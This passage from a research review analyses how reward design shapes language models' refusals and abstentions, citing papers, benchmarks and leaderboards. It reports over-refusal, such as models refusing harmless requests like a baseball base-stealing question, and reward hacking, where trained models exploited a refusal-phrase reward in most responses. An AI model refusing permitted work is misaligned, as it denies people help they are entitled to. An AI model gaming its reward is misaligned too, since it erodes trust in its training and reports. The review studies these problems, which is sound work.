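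Kumaran's findings are a weaker objection to RLCR because they come from released models, not versions trained with RLCR. RLCR lowers the reward when confidence departs from correctness for any reason, including a readiness to commit. On HotpotQA, the score for how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones rose from 0.50 with the binary reward to 0.69 with RLCR, so RLCR did tie confidence more closely to correctness. A score of 0.69 still leaves room for a large component of confidence that is unrelated to correctness. Repeating Kumaran's analysis on a model before and after RLCR would show how much of that component the reward removes, especially on unfamiliar questions.

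## Refusing harmful requests: rule-based rewards and safe-completions

A model may well be able to give accurate bomb-making instructions, so its confidence in an answer doesn't indicate whether it should give one. It can err either by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal.

The costs of these errors set a threshold in much the same way as before. Suppose that answering a harmless request earns 1 point, answering a harmful one loses *C* points, and refusing earns 0. If a request has probability *h* of being harmful, answering earns (1 − *h*) − *hC* on average, so it is the better choice when

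*h* < 1 / (1 + *C*).

With *C* = 9, the model should refuse anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. This is the earlier confidence threshold with 1 − *h* in place of *q* and *C* in place of λ.

When requests may be harmful, a model's refusals can only be calibrated relative to the developer's written policy. An answer key can settle whether a birthday is right, but not whether a question about car thieves' methods is harmful, or how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. The developer has to decide both. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence on policy explicit. Its Configurable Safety Reward Model takes the written guidelines as input along with the response, so a developer can make the reward stricter without retraining the reward model.

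XSTest and OR-Bench are benchmarks that measure over-refusal. XSTest consists of 250 hand-written safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OR-Bench's developers tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

### Rule-based rewards

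*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried to reduce both errors at once. The researchers first trained a model on ordinary human preference data, in which annotators rated several responses to each request. The model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set.

The annotators' data caused this. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal that annotators had rated poorly, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score refusing a harmless request almost as highly as answering it, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers added a bad refusal to every harmless request and trained a second model, which became their baseline.

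Their alternative splits the policy into short yes-or-no statements about a response, called propositions. Examples are that the response apologises, that it declines to help, that it judges the user, or that it contains disallowed content. A grader, itself a language model, reads the request and the response and gives each statement a probability φ of being true. The total reward is

*R*(total) = *R*(helpfulness) + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ,

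where *R*(helpfulness) comes from a reward model trained only on how helpful people found each response. The policy says whether each request calls for an answer, a brief refusal or, in cases such as self-harm, a sympathetic one. This determines which statements count for or against the response.

To set the weights *w*, Mu and colleagues generated four responses, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, to each of about 6,700 requests. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better response in each pair scored at least one point higher. If the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions 3 points and a polite refusal 1, the rules have to shift the difference by 3 points to put the refusal one point ahead. On harmless requests, the same procedure puts refusals below answers.

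The method needed human labels for only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. It also needed a capable grader, since the largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

The table shows both errors for their largest models. The last column covers 790 real chat requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses.

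| Training data or reward | Disallowed content: human raters | Harmless requests refused: human raters | Disallowed content: automated | Harmless requests refused: automated | Unsafe responses to flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 14.3% |
| With human safety data | 0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 1.2% |
| With rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

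The human-data model was the safest, but it refused about one in seven harmless requests. It refused a question about the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, which the rule-based model answered.

The first column probably makes the models look safer than they are. It seems to count disallowed content as a share of all responses, but about four in five requests in the human evaluation were harmless, so the rate on harmful requests alone could be up to five times as high. The last column is a better measure of safety, and its grades don't rely on the statements used to train the model.

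Mu and colleagues combine the two errors in an F1 score that weights them equally. The rule-based model scores 97.1, the helpfulness-only model 95.8 and the human-data model 91.7. But equal weighting is a policy choice. On the human ratings, the rule-based model is better than the human-data model only if one percentage point of disallowed content is no worse than about 4.5 points of over-refusal. On the automated ratings, the break-even point is about 2. A developer worried about weapons might reasonably prefer the human-data model.

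That developer could also give the rules more weight. In a test with a smaller model, the researchers set the weights by hand and then multiplied them by ten. Disallowed content fell from 3.8% to 1.4%, and over-refusal rose from 9.7% to 12.3%. A human-data model of the same size had 0.7% disallowed content and 24.7% over-refusal, so the model with the heavier weights was nearly as safe and over-refused about half as often.

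### Safe-completions

Rule-based rewards still divided requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the difficulty with a dual-use request, a question about igniting fireworks that could come from someone planning a display or someone building explosives. OpenAI's o3, trained to comply or refuse, treated the question as benign and gave full technical specifications. GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

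GPT-5's training used a different reward, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out. One reward model scores the response's safety *s* from 0 for a clear or severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness *u* from 0 to 1, and gives credit both for doing the task and for offering useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is

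*r* = *u* × *s*.

Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 1, a general overview 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1. If only the full answer violates the policy, its safety score is 0 and the other two score 1. Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the full answer a reward of 0 and the overview 0.6. Adding the scores would give the full answer 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

The product also sets a threshold for giving the full answer. If that answer scores 1 when it is fully safe, which has probability *p*, and 0 otherwise, its average score is *p*. This is higher than the overview's score when *p* is above 0.6, and higher than a bare refusal's when *p* is above 0.1. A more useful fallback therefore makes the model more cautious, as a higher reward for "I don't know" does.

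One weakness is that the product cannot fall below zero, so a reply with dangerous instructions earns the same reward as a safe but useless one. If two violations both score zero for safety, the developer can't penalize one more than the other, even if they consider it a hundred times worse.

When OpenAI changed the reward, it also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but should still refuse a user who states an intention to hurt someone.

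Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, data and general ability. A model graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, and only safe responses counted toward the helpfulness score.

| Type of request | Safety: controlled pair | Helpfulness: controlled pair | Safety: GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
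|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of over 1 point | 10 points higher |

The large gain on malicious requests may partly reflect the scoring scale. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2 and a useful alternative gets 3, so a model can gain a point or more by adding advice or an alternative to its refusal. The gain on harmless requests, where less over-refusal would show up, was small. Yuan and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate, so their results can't be compared directly with those for rule-based rewards.

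Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated grades. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe in the controlled comparison, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

The remaining errors were also less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This difference can't be attributed to the reward alone, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

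### What happens when the reward changes

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides the clearest test of the reward itself. It compares two rewards for training Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts. The safety-only reward gave 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. The hybrid reward gave a safe answer its helpfulness score, but capped the score at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. The table shows the results without extended reasoning, with two different models judging safety.

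| Reward | Safe: Qwen3-235B as judge | Safe: WildGuard as judge | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and it is unclear from the report which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all of them, the safety-only model must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, because refusing every harmful one would give a refusal rate of only 90.5%. In that case, the hybrid model would have handled most harmful prompts safely without refusing, which is roughly the goal of safe-completion training. It is uncertain how safely it handled them, because the two judges differ by almost 12 points.

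Experiments in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) support the same conclusion. The researchers trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward strongly favoured refusal, and another also checked the response for keywords from a reference answer. A larger model judged how often responses exploited the reward instead of doing the task, for example by refusing harmless questions. The share of such responses fell from 42.6% with the first reward to 25.5% with the second in the smallest model, and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the largest. These figures include other kinds of exploitation, so they are not over-refusal rates.

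Yao and colleagues also tried an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. GRPO models exploited this reward in 48% to 53% of responses, and RLOO models in 67% to 68%. The researchers attribute the difference to group normalisation, which dilutes extreme rewards. Normalisation may therefore limit the effect of a badly chosen reward, though it can also hide a well-chosen penalty.

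Many newer rewards score the two errors separately. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On a sensitive but not harmful prompt, a safe response earns 0.5 points, plus 1 more if it complies. If complying with a harmful prompt earns nothing, a model unsure which kind of prompt it has should refuse when the chance that the prompt is harmful is above 40%. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when safety and over-refusal had nearly equal weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The paper's final reward gives safety much more weight.

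Which part of the response gets the reward also matters. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model's reasoning often only justifies a refusal the model has already decided on. They reward the model for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning and for then giving a safe answer. Applying both rewards to the whole response made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. The model stayed helpful when the first reward applied only to the reasoning and the second only to the answer, and its final answers to harmful prompts were equally safe. DCPO solves a similar problem by using separate advantages for answers and confidence.

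The trade-off remains even when training includes harmless prompts, which Kim and Kumar add to prevent a collapse into refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on harmful and harmless prompts with a judge that considers context. Reinforcement learning still tended to improve refusal of harmful requests while reducing compliance with harmless ones, and a later training stage had the opposite effect.

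### Over-refusal in current models

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts asked for the same task with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, so the companies haven't settled on a common threshold for refusal.

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right requests, so the researchers also used Youden's J, which here measures how much more often a model refuses dual-use prompts than harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones.

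J scores refusal as the correct response to a dual-use prompt, which many biologists would dispute. Nine of 18 frontier models gave hedged, partial help with such prompts. This may be what a safe-completion policy is meant to produce, but counting refusals doesn't distinguish it from full compliance.

The figures may also be weak evidence about the models' rewards. Almost all of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same reason code, and Weidener and colleagues think these refusals came from the company's API rather than the models. Among the non-Anthropic models in a smaller test, changing the system message moved refusal rates by 27 to 87 percentage points.

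### Harm and ignorance

For both hard questions and harmful requests, how often a model learns to refuse depends on how heavily the reward penalizes needless refusals relative to answers the model should have withheld. If the reward doesn't penalize needless refusals, the model can learn to refuse nearly everything.

The information available to the model is different, however. A developer can estimate a model's chance of answering a factual question correctly by sampling eight answers and checking them, but sampling answers to a question about fireworks doesn't show who is asking. The model also has to choose between answering fully and refusing less often, because a general overview can help a legitimate user while leaving out the dangerous details.

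## Deployed models that differ in how often they admit ignorance

In most experiments so far, researchers changed the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. Two commercial models can differ in size, training data, instructions and reward, so a difference in how often they decline to answer could have many causes. The most useful comparisons are between models that know about the same amount but decline at very different rates.

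### OpenAI's two small models

o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini differ in how often they admit ignorance. OpenAI published figures for both in September 2025, when Kalai and colleagues compared them on SimpleQA without web search.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

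GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more questions per hundred than o4-mini and gave only two fewer correct answers. It lost about 4 correct answers per 100 additional abstentions, whereas o4-mini would have lost 24 by declining questions at random. The true loss may be larger, because GPT-5-thinking-mini may know some facts that o4-mini doesn't.

Still, GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it answered. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, it would score −4 and o4-mini −51, while a model that declined every question would score 0. A model that answered only when it had a better than 50% chance of being right would be right on more than half of the questions it answered. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore either answers at lower confidence than that or is often overconfident about obscure facts.

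A reward that scored "I don't know" above a wrong answer could have produced this difference. But OpenAI's post doesn't describe the reward used to train either model, so this explanation is an inference from their behaviour.

### Claude and OpenAI models on the same questions

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI's half, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025), compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, again without web search.

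One test used facts from Wikidata to ask about real people, such as what birth date to put in someone's infobox or what to include in a short biography. The Claude models rarely gave false information, mainly because they refused so often. Their refusal rate reached 70% across OpenAI's hallucination tests. On the test about people, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also many more false ones.

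When asked for a biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century American sculptor, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information about her. o3 wrote a biography that OpenAI counted as correct. But when a question assumed that the dead poet Asa Benveniste had faced "allegations", o3 accepted the premise and both Claude models declined.

The SimpleQA results are harder to interpret. The two Claude models declined far more questions than o3, but OpenAI found that their ratio of correct to wrong answers was roughly the same as o3's.

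This could mean that Claude declined the wrong questions, or that it knew less than o3. Suppose o3 answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, while Claude answers 30 of them and gets 15 right. If Claude would have got 50 right by answering all 100, it chose its 30 no better than chance. If it would have got only 20 right, it answered 15 of those 20 and chose very well. Making Claude answer every question would have shown which explanation was correct, but OpenAI didn't report such a test.

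The results by subject suggest that Sonnet 4 sometimes answered questions it should have refused. On questions about music and entertainment, it refused 81% and got only 25% of the rest right, while Opus 4 refused 62% and got 50% of the rest right. Both models refused about 33% of history questions, a subject in which their knowledge was stronger.

Some refusals had nothing to do with ignorance. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where Dhruv Rathee, an Indian YouTuber, got married, treating the question as inappropriate. A grader that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and refused counts this the same as "I don't know". Part of Claude's high refusal rate may therefore come from privacy training, which is separate from the threshold for uncertain answers.

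The tests also affected the comparison. SimpleQA's questions were designed to be hard for ChatGPT, which puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In the test about people, a single wrong detail made a whole biography count as a hallucination, which favours models that refuse. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise.

### What a hallucination rate leaves out

AA-Omniscience makes it possible to compare many more models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argue that a benchmark should test whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, as well as whether its answers are correct.

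A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Two of the scores measure how well a model handles its ignorance:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

net score = correct − wrong

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. The net score, a percentage of all questions, runs from −100 to 100. It scores answers the same way as TruthRL's reward, so it implies a threshold of 0.5.

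The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers out of the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for April 2026 gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so GPT-5.5 must have answered 37% of all questions wrongly. Since it didn't answer 43% correctly, its hallucination rate is 37/43, or 86%.

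A low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small can store far fewer facts than a frontier model, so it probably reached this rate by declining nearly every question it would have got wrong, and perhaps many it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues point out that ignorance can make refusal easier. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

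According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the benchmark's launch announcement, all but three of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would therefore have placed fourth at launch, with a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

A reported rate of zero can also be a mistake. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus at 0%, probably because the page showed missing values as zero. The benchmark's paper gives Claude 4.1 Opus a net score of 4.8. If the model never answered wrongly, that score would equal its accuracy, meaning it answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, which is hard to believe of a leading model.

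The rate even falls when a model declines questions that it would have got right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 75%. If it also declines 10 of the 60 it got right, the rate drops to 60%, because the 30 wrong answers are now out of 50 responses that are not correct, up from 40.

This matters because the rate now counts towards a widely followed ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the benchmark 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index and gives another 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Let *A* be a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, both between 0 and 1. If the model answers one more question with probability *q* of being right, its index changes in proportion to

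10*q* − 5(1 − *q* + *qH*)/(1 − *A*).

Answering therefore raises the index only when

*q* > 1/(3 − 2*A* − *H*).

The threshold is 0.67 for a model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 50%. It is about 1 for a model with GPT-5.5's figures, so that model could slightly raise its index by declining almost any question it now answers. Artificial Analysis probably didn't intend this, but it would give a developer who trained a model to do well on the index a reason to make the model decline more often than the net score alone would justify.

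### Three developers' models over a year

Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026 as version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions, so the table covers only version 1.

The leaderboard summaries give net scores and accuracies for the top three models on each measure. The other figures in the table follow from the formulas and could be off by about four points because of rounding. "At most" means that the model was not among the three most accurate, so the table gives only upper limits for its accuracy and hallucination rate.

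| Developer | Model | Leaderboard | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 21% | 44 | at most 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | – | – | 4.8 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | at most 54% | at most 40% | 14 | at most 87% |
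| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | at most 56% | at most 30% | 26 | at most 68% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 49% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score was 17 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than its predecessor but no more correct ones. It abstained or gave a partial answer on about 23% of questions, up from 4%. In contrast, at least 11 points of Claude Fable 5.1's gain came from additional correct answers.

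The Gemini pair is the best evidence on this leaderboard that a developer can greatly change how often a frontier model declines without changing how much it knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 5 correct answers per 100 additional abstentions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro would have lost 58 by declining at random. As with OpenAI's small models, gains in knowledge could have offset part of the loss. Still, Google must have changed something that let the model use information about its own limits, and a reward that scores abstentions differently from errors is an obvious candidate.

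Anthropic's models don't all fit their reputation for caution. The Claude 4 models refused up to 70% of the time in OpenAI's tests, but a year later Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to almost three in four of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose. The leaderboard also labels this entry as having a fallback, which suggests that another Claude model may have written some of the answers. Still, frequent refusal by some of a company's models doesn't mean that its later models will also refuse often.

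GPT-6 Astra's rate is at most about 60%, or 64% allowing for rounding, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5 five months earlier. The reduction is large, but its exact size is unclear because Astra's accuracy was not among the top three.

#### Gemini 4 and the new questions

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, had the second lowest, 11%. The table gives their results on the new questions, with two Claude models for comparison. "I don't know" responses and partial answers make up the remainder.

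| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | at most 46 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | 48 | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |

Argon gave very few wrong answers, but it must have abstained or answered only partially on at least about half of the questions. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, and with so few errors its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Carbon made slightly more errors but gave at least ten more correct answers per hundred questions, which is why it had the highest net score.

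Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of λ for each wrong answer, Carbon scores about 59 − 5λ and Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22λ, so Carbon scores higher when λ is above roughly 0.5. Fable gets more answers right and might suit someone who can easily check them, but Carbon would be better for someone who has to rely on the answers.

GPT-5.5 and Argon are at opposite extremes. GPT-5.5 answered about 94% of the version 1 questions, and roughly two in five of those answers were wrong. Argon answered around half of the version 1.1 questions or fewer, and was rarely wrong. Their rates of 86% and 4% aren't exactly comparable because the questions changed, but that change can't explain most of the gap. Fable 5.1 appeared on both leaderboards, and its rate was about 73% with the old questions and 69% with the new ones.

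### What developers have disclosed about training

Leaderboards record how models behave, but very different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour. Developers' technical reports are better evidence of why models behave as they do, although the reports discussed below cover older models than those in the last table.

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove or questions that required a broken search tool. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. This resembles the explained refusals in *Abstain-R1*, where the question itself is defective. A model could learn this well and still guess at a birthday it doesn't know, because a missing fact doesn't produce an error message the way a broken tool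 does.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a method that teaches refusal by imitation, without needing a reward for abstaining. Meta took passages from Llama 3's pretraining data, had the model write a factual question about each one, and sampled several answers. A Llama 3 model checked the answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta had the model write a refusal and added it to the fine-tuning data. As in R-Tuning, the labels depended on what the model got wrong.

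According to *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek rewarded the model on reasoning tasks for correct and properly formatted final answers, and a later stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness. On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, R1 got 63.7% right, compared with 68.0% for the older DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to refusals caused by the harmlessness training, and says that R1 would have scored above 70% without it.

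These three disclosures describe three different causes of refusal, which is a good reason not to infer a particular reward from a hallucination rate. The figures for the change between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are consistent with a separate score for "I don't know", but also with examples like Meta's.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Differences in knowledge explain much of the variation in models' accuracy but little of the variation in how often they refuse to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Artificial Analysis found a strong correlation between model size and accuracy, but none between size and hallucination rate. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had accuracies between 55% and 57%, while their hallucination rates ranged from 49% to 91%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI,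 reports that GPT-5.5 knew more than its competitors but admitted ignorance less often.

More knowledge still raises the net score, so a developer can raise a model's rank without improving refusal. If Claude Fable 5.1 had kept its hallucination rate but had Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, its net score would have been about 22 instead of 43.

Longer reasoning is another possible cause. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, its reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that they may have used their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know the answer. But o4-mini, which also reasons before it answers, declined only 1% of the questions. In OpenAI's test about people, GPT-4o did better than o3 and o4-mini. Reasoning may allow a model to recognise that it doesn't know an answer, but the model must also have learned to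 decline in that case.

Results at different effort settings on the AA-Omniscience leaderboards support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort, and GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by one point between the same two settings. These are neighbouring settings near the top of the range, so the results don't show what happens when a model barely reasons, but they make it unlikely that a little more reasoning would make GPT-5.5 behave like Argon.

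OpenAI explained the errors in the cross-evaluation differently, saying that developers optimise the models on the assumption that they can browse the web. Browsing makes the SimpleQA questions almost trivial. A model trained this way would rarely need to say "I don't know", because it could search instead, and it might keep answering even without the search tool.

This explanation is compatible with one based on the reward. If searching nearly always leads to a correct answer during training, the model gets little practice at declining, even when the penalty for errors is large. This lack of practice matters less to users who always have search turned on. Artificial Analysis responds in its launch announcement that a model needs some knowledge to search well. A model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will look for the wrong thing when the user means the Model Context Protocol,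 a standard for connecting models to tools.

Instructions can also change how often a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions with consistent prompts, so the wording alone can't explain the gaps. But models can respond differently to the same wording, as they did when Mohamadi's group stated penalties in the prompt. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Argon could reflect how closely each model follows a request to be careful, a behavior that developers also train.

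Grading is a smaller concern. A grader that marks vague answers as partial instead of wrong lowers the measured hallucination rate of a model that hedges. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the benchmark's grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It changed the graders of two other tests at the same time, and most models moved by less than one point on the overall index. The new grader makes comparisons between April and September slightly uncertain, but not enough to matter for differences of 20 points or more. The comparison within the Gemini 3 pair is more reliable because both results come from the same leaderboard.

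Models might also have seen the published questions in training. Version 1.1 has a new public set. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. Memorisation therefore can't explain the large gaps on that version.

The most likely cause of the largest gaps is some difference in post-training, because knowledge, reasoning and grading don't explain why models that know the same amount decline to answer at very different rates. It is unclear whether the developers changed the reward, the examples the model imitates, or how it responds to instructions. A developer could test the reward's effect by training two copies of the same model with different scores for "I don't know", as the academic groups did with small models.

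### Claude's "can't answer" circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal processes that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They measured how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another.

Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in Claude that is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude recognises the name, the group is suppressed, and Claude answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, Claude declines to answer because nothing suppresses the group.

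The researchers tested whether these features caused the behaviour by changing them directly. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features or inhibited the "can't answer" ones, Claude answered that Michael Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the experiment covered one small model and a few kinds of question.

Claude's default of declining must have come from training after pretraining, since learning to continue text wouldn't make a model decline a user's question. A reward that scores refusal above a wrong answer could have produced it, and so could imitating refusals about unfamiliar people, like those in Meta's data. The circuit shows how Claude declines, but not which kind of training taught it to.

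This circuit reveals a weakness that either kind of training could leave. It responds largely to whether a name is familiar, whereas the threshold formula compares the error penalty with the chance that an answer is right. Familiarity usually goes with a higher chance of being right, because a model tends to know more about people it has read about often. But when Claude recognises a name and doesn't know the fact in question, the familiar name can suppress the default refusal, and Claude then makes something up.

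The cross-evaluation fits this account. When the Claude 4 models did answer questions about people, they were often answering about well-known figures such as King Constantine II of Greece. They declined to write about Sarah Fisher Ames, whose name is much less familiar.

This suggests that the choice of questions matters as much as the penalty when a developer designs a reward. If every question the model should decline is about an unfamiliar name, the model can earn the full reward just by checking whether it recognises the name. Including obscure questions about famous people would prevent this, because the model would lose points for answering based on recognition alone.

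The circuit might also help explain why a model as knowledgeable as Claude Fable 5.1 has such a high hallucination rate. A model trained on more text recognises more names, so more of the questions it can't answer will contain names it recognises. This is speculation, since Lindsey and colleagues studied a much older and smaller model. Anthropic could test it by checking whether Fable's wrong answers are concentrated in questions about familiar names.
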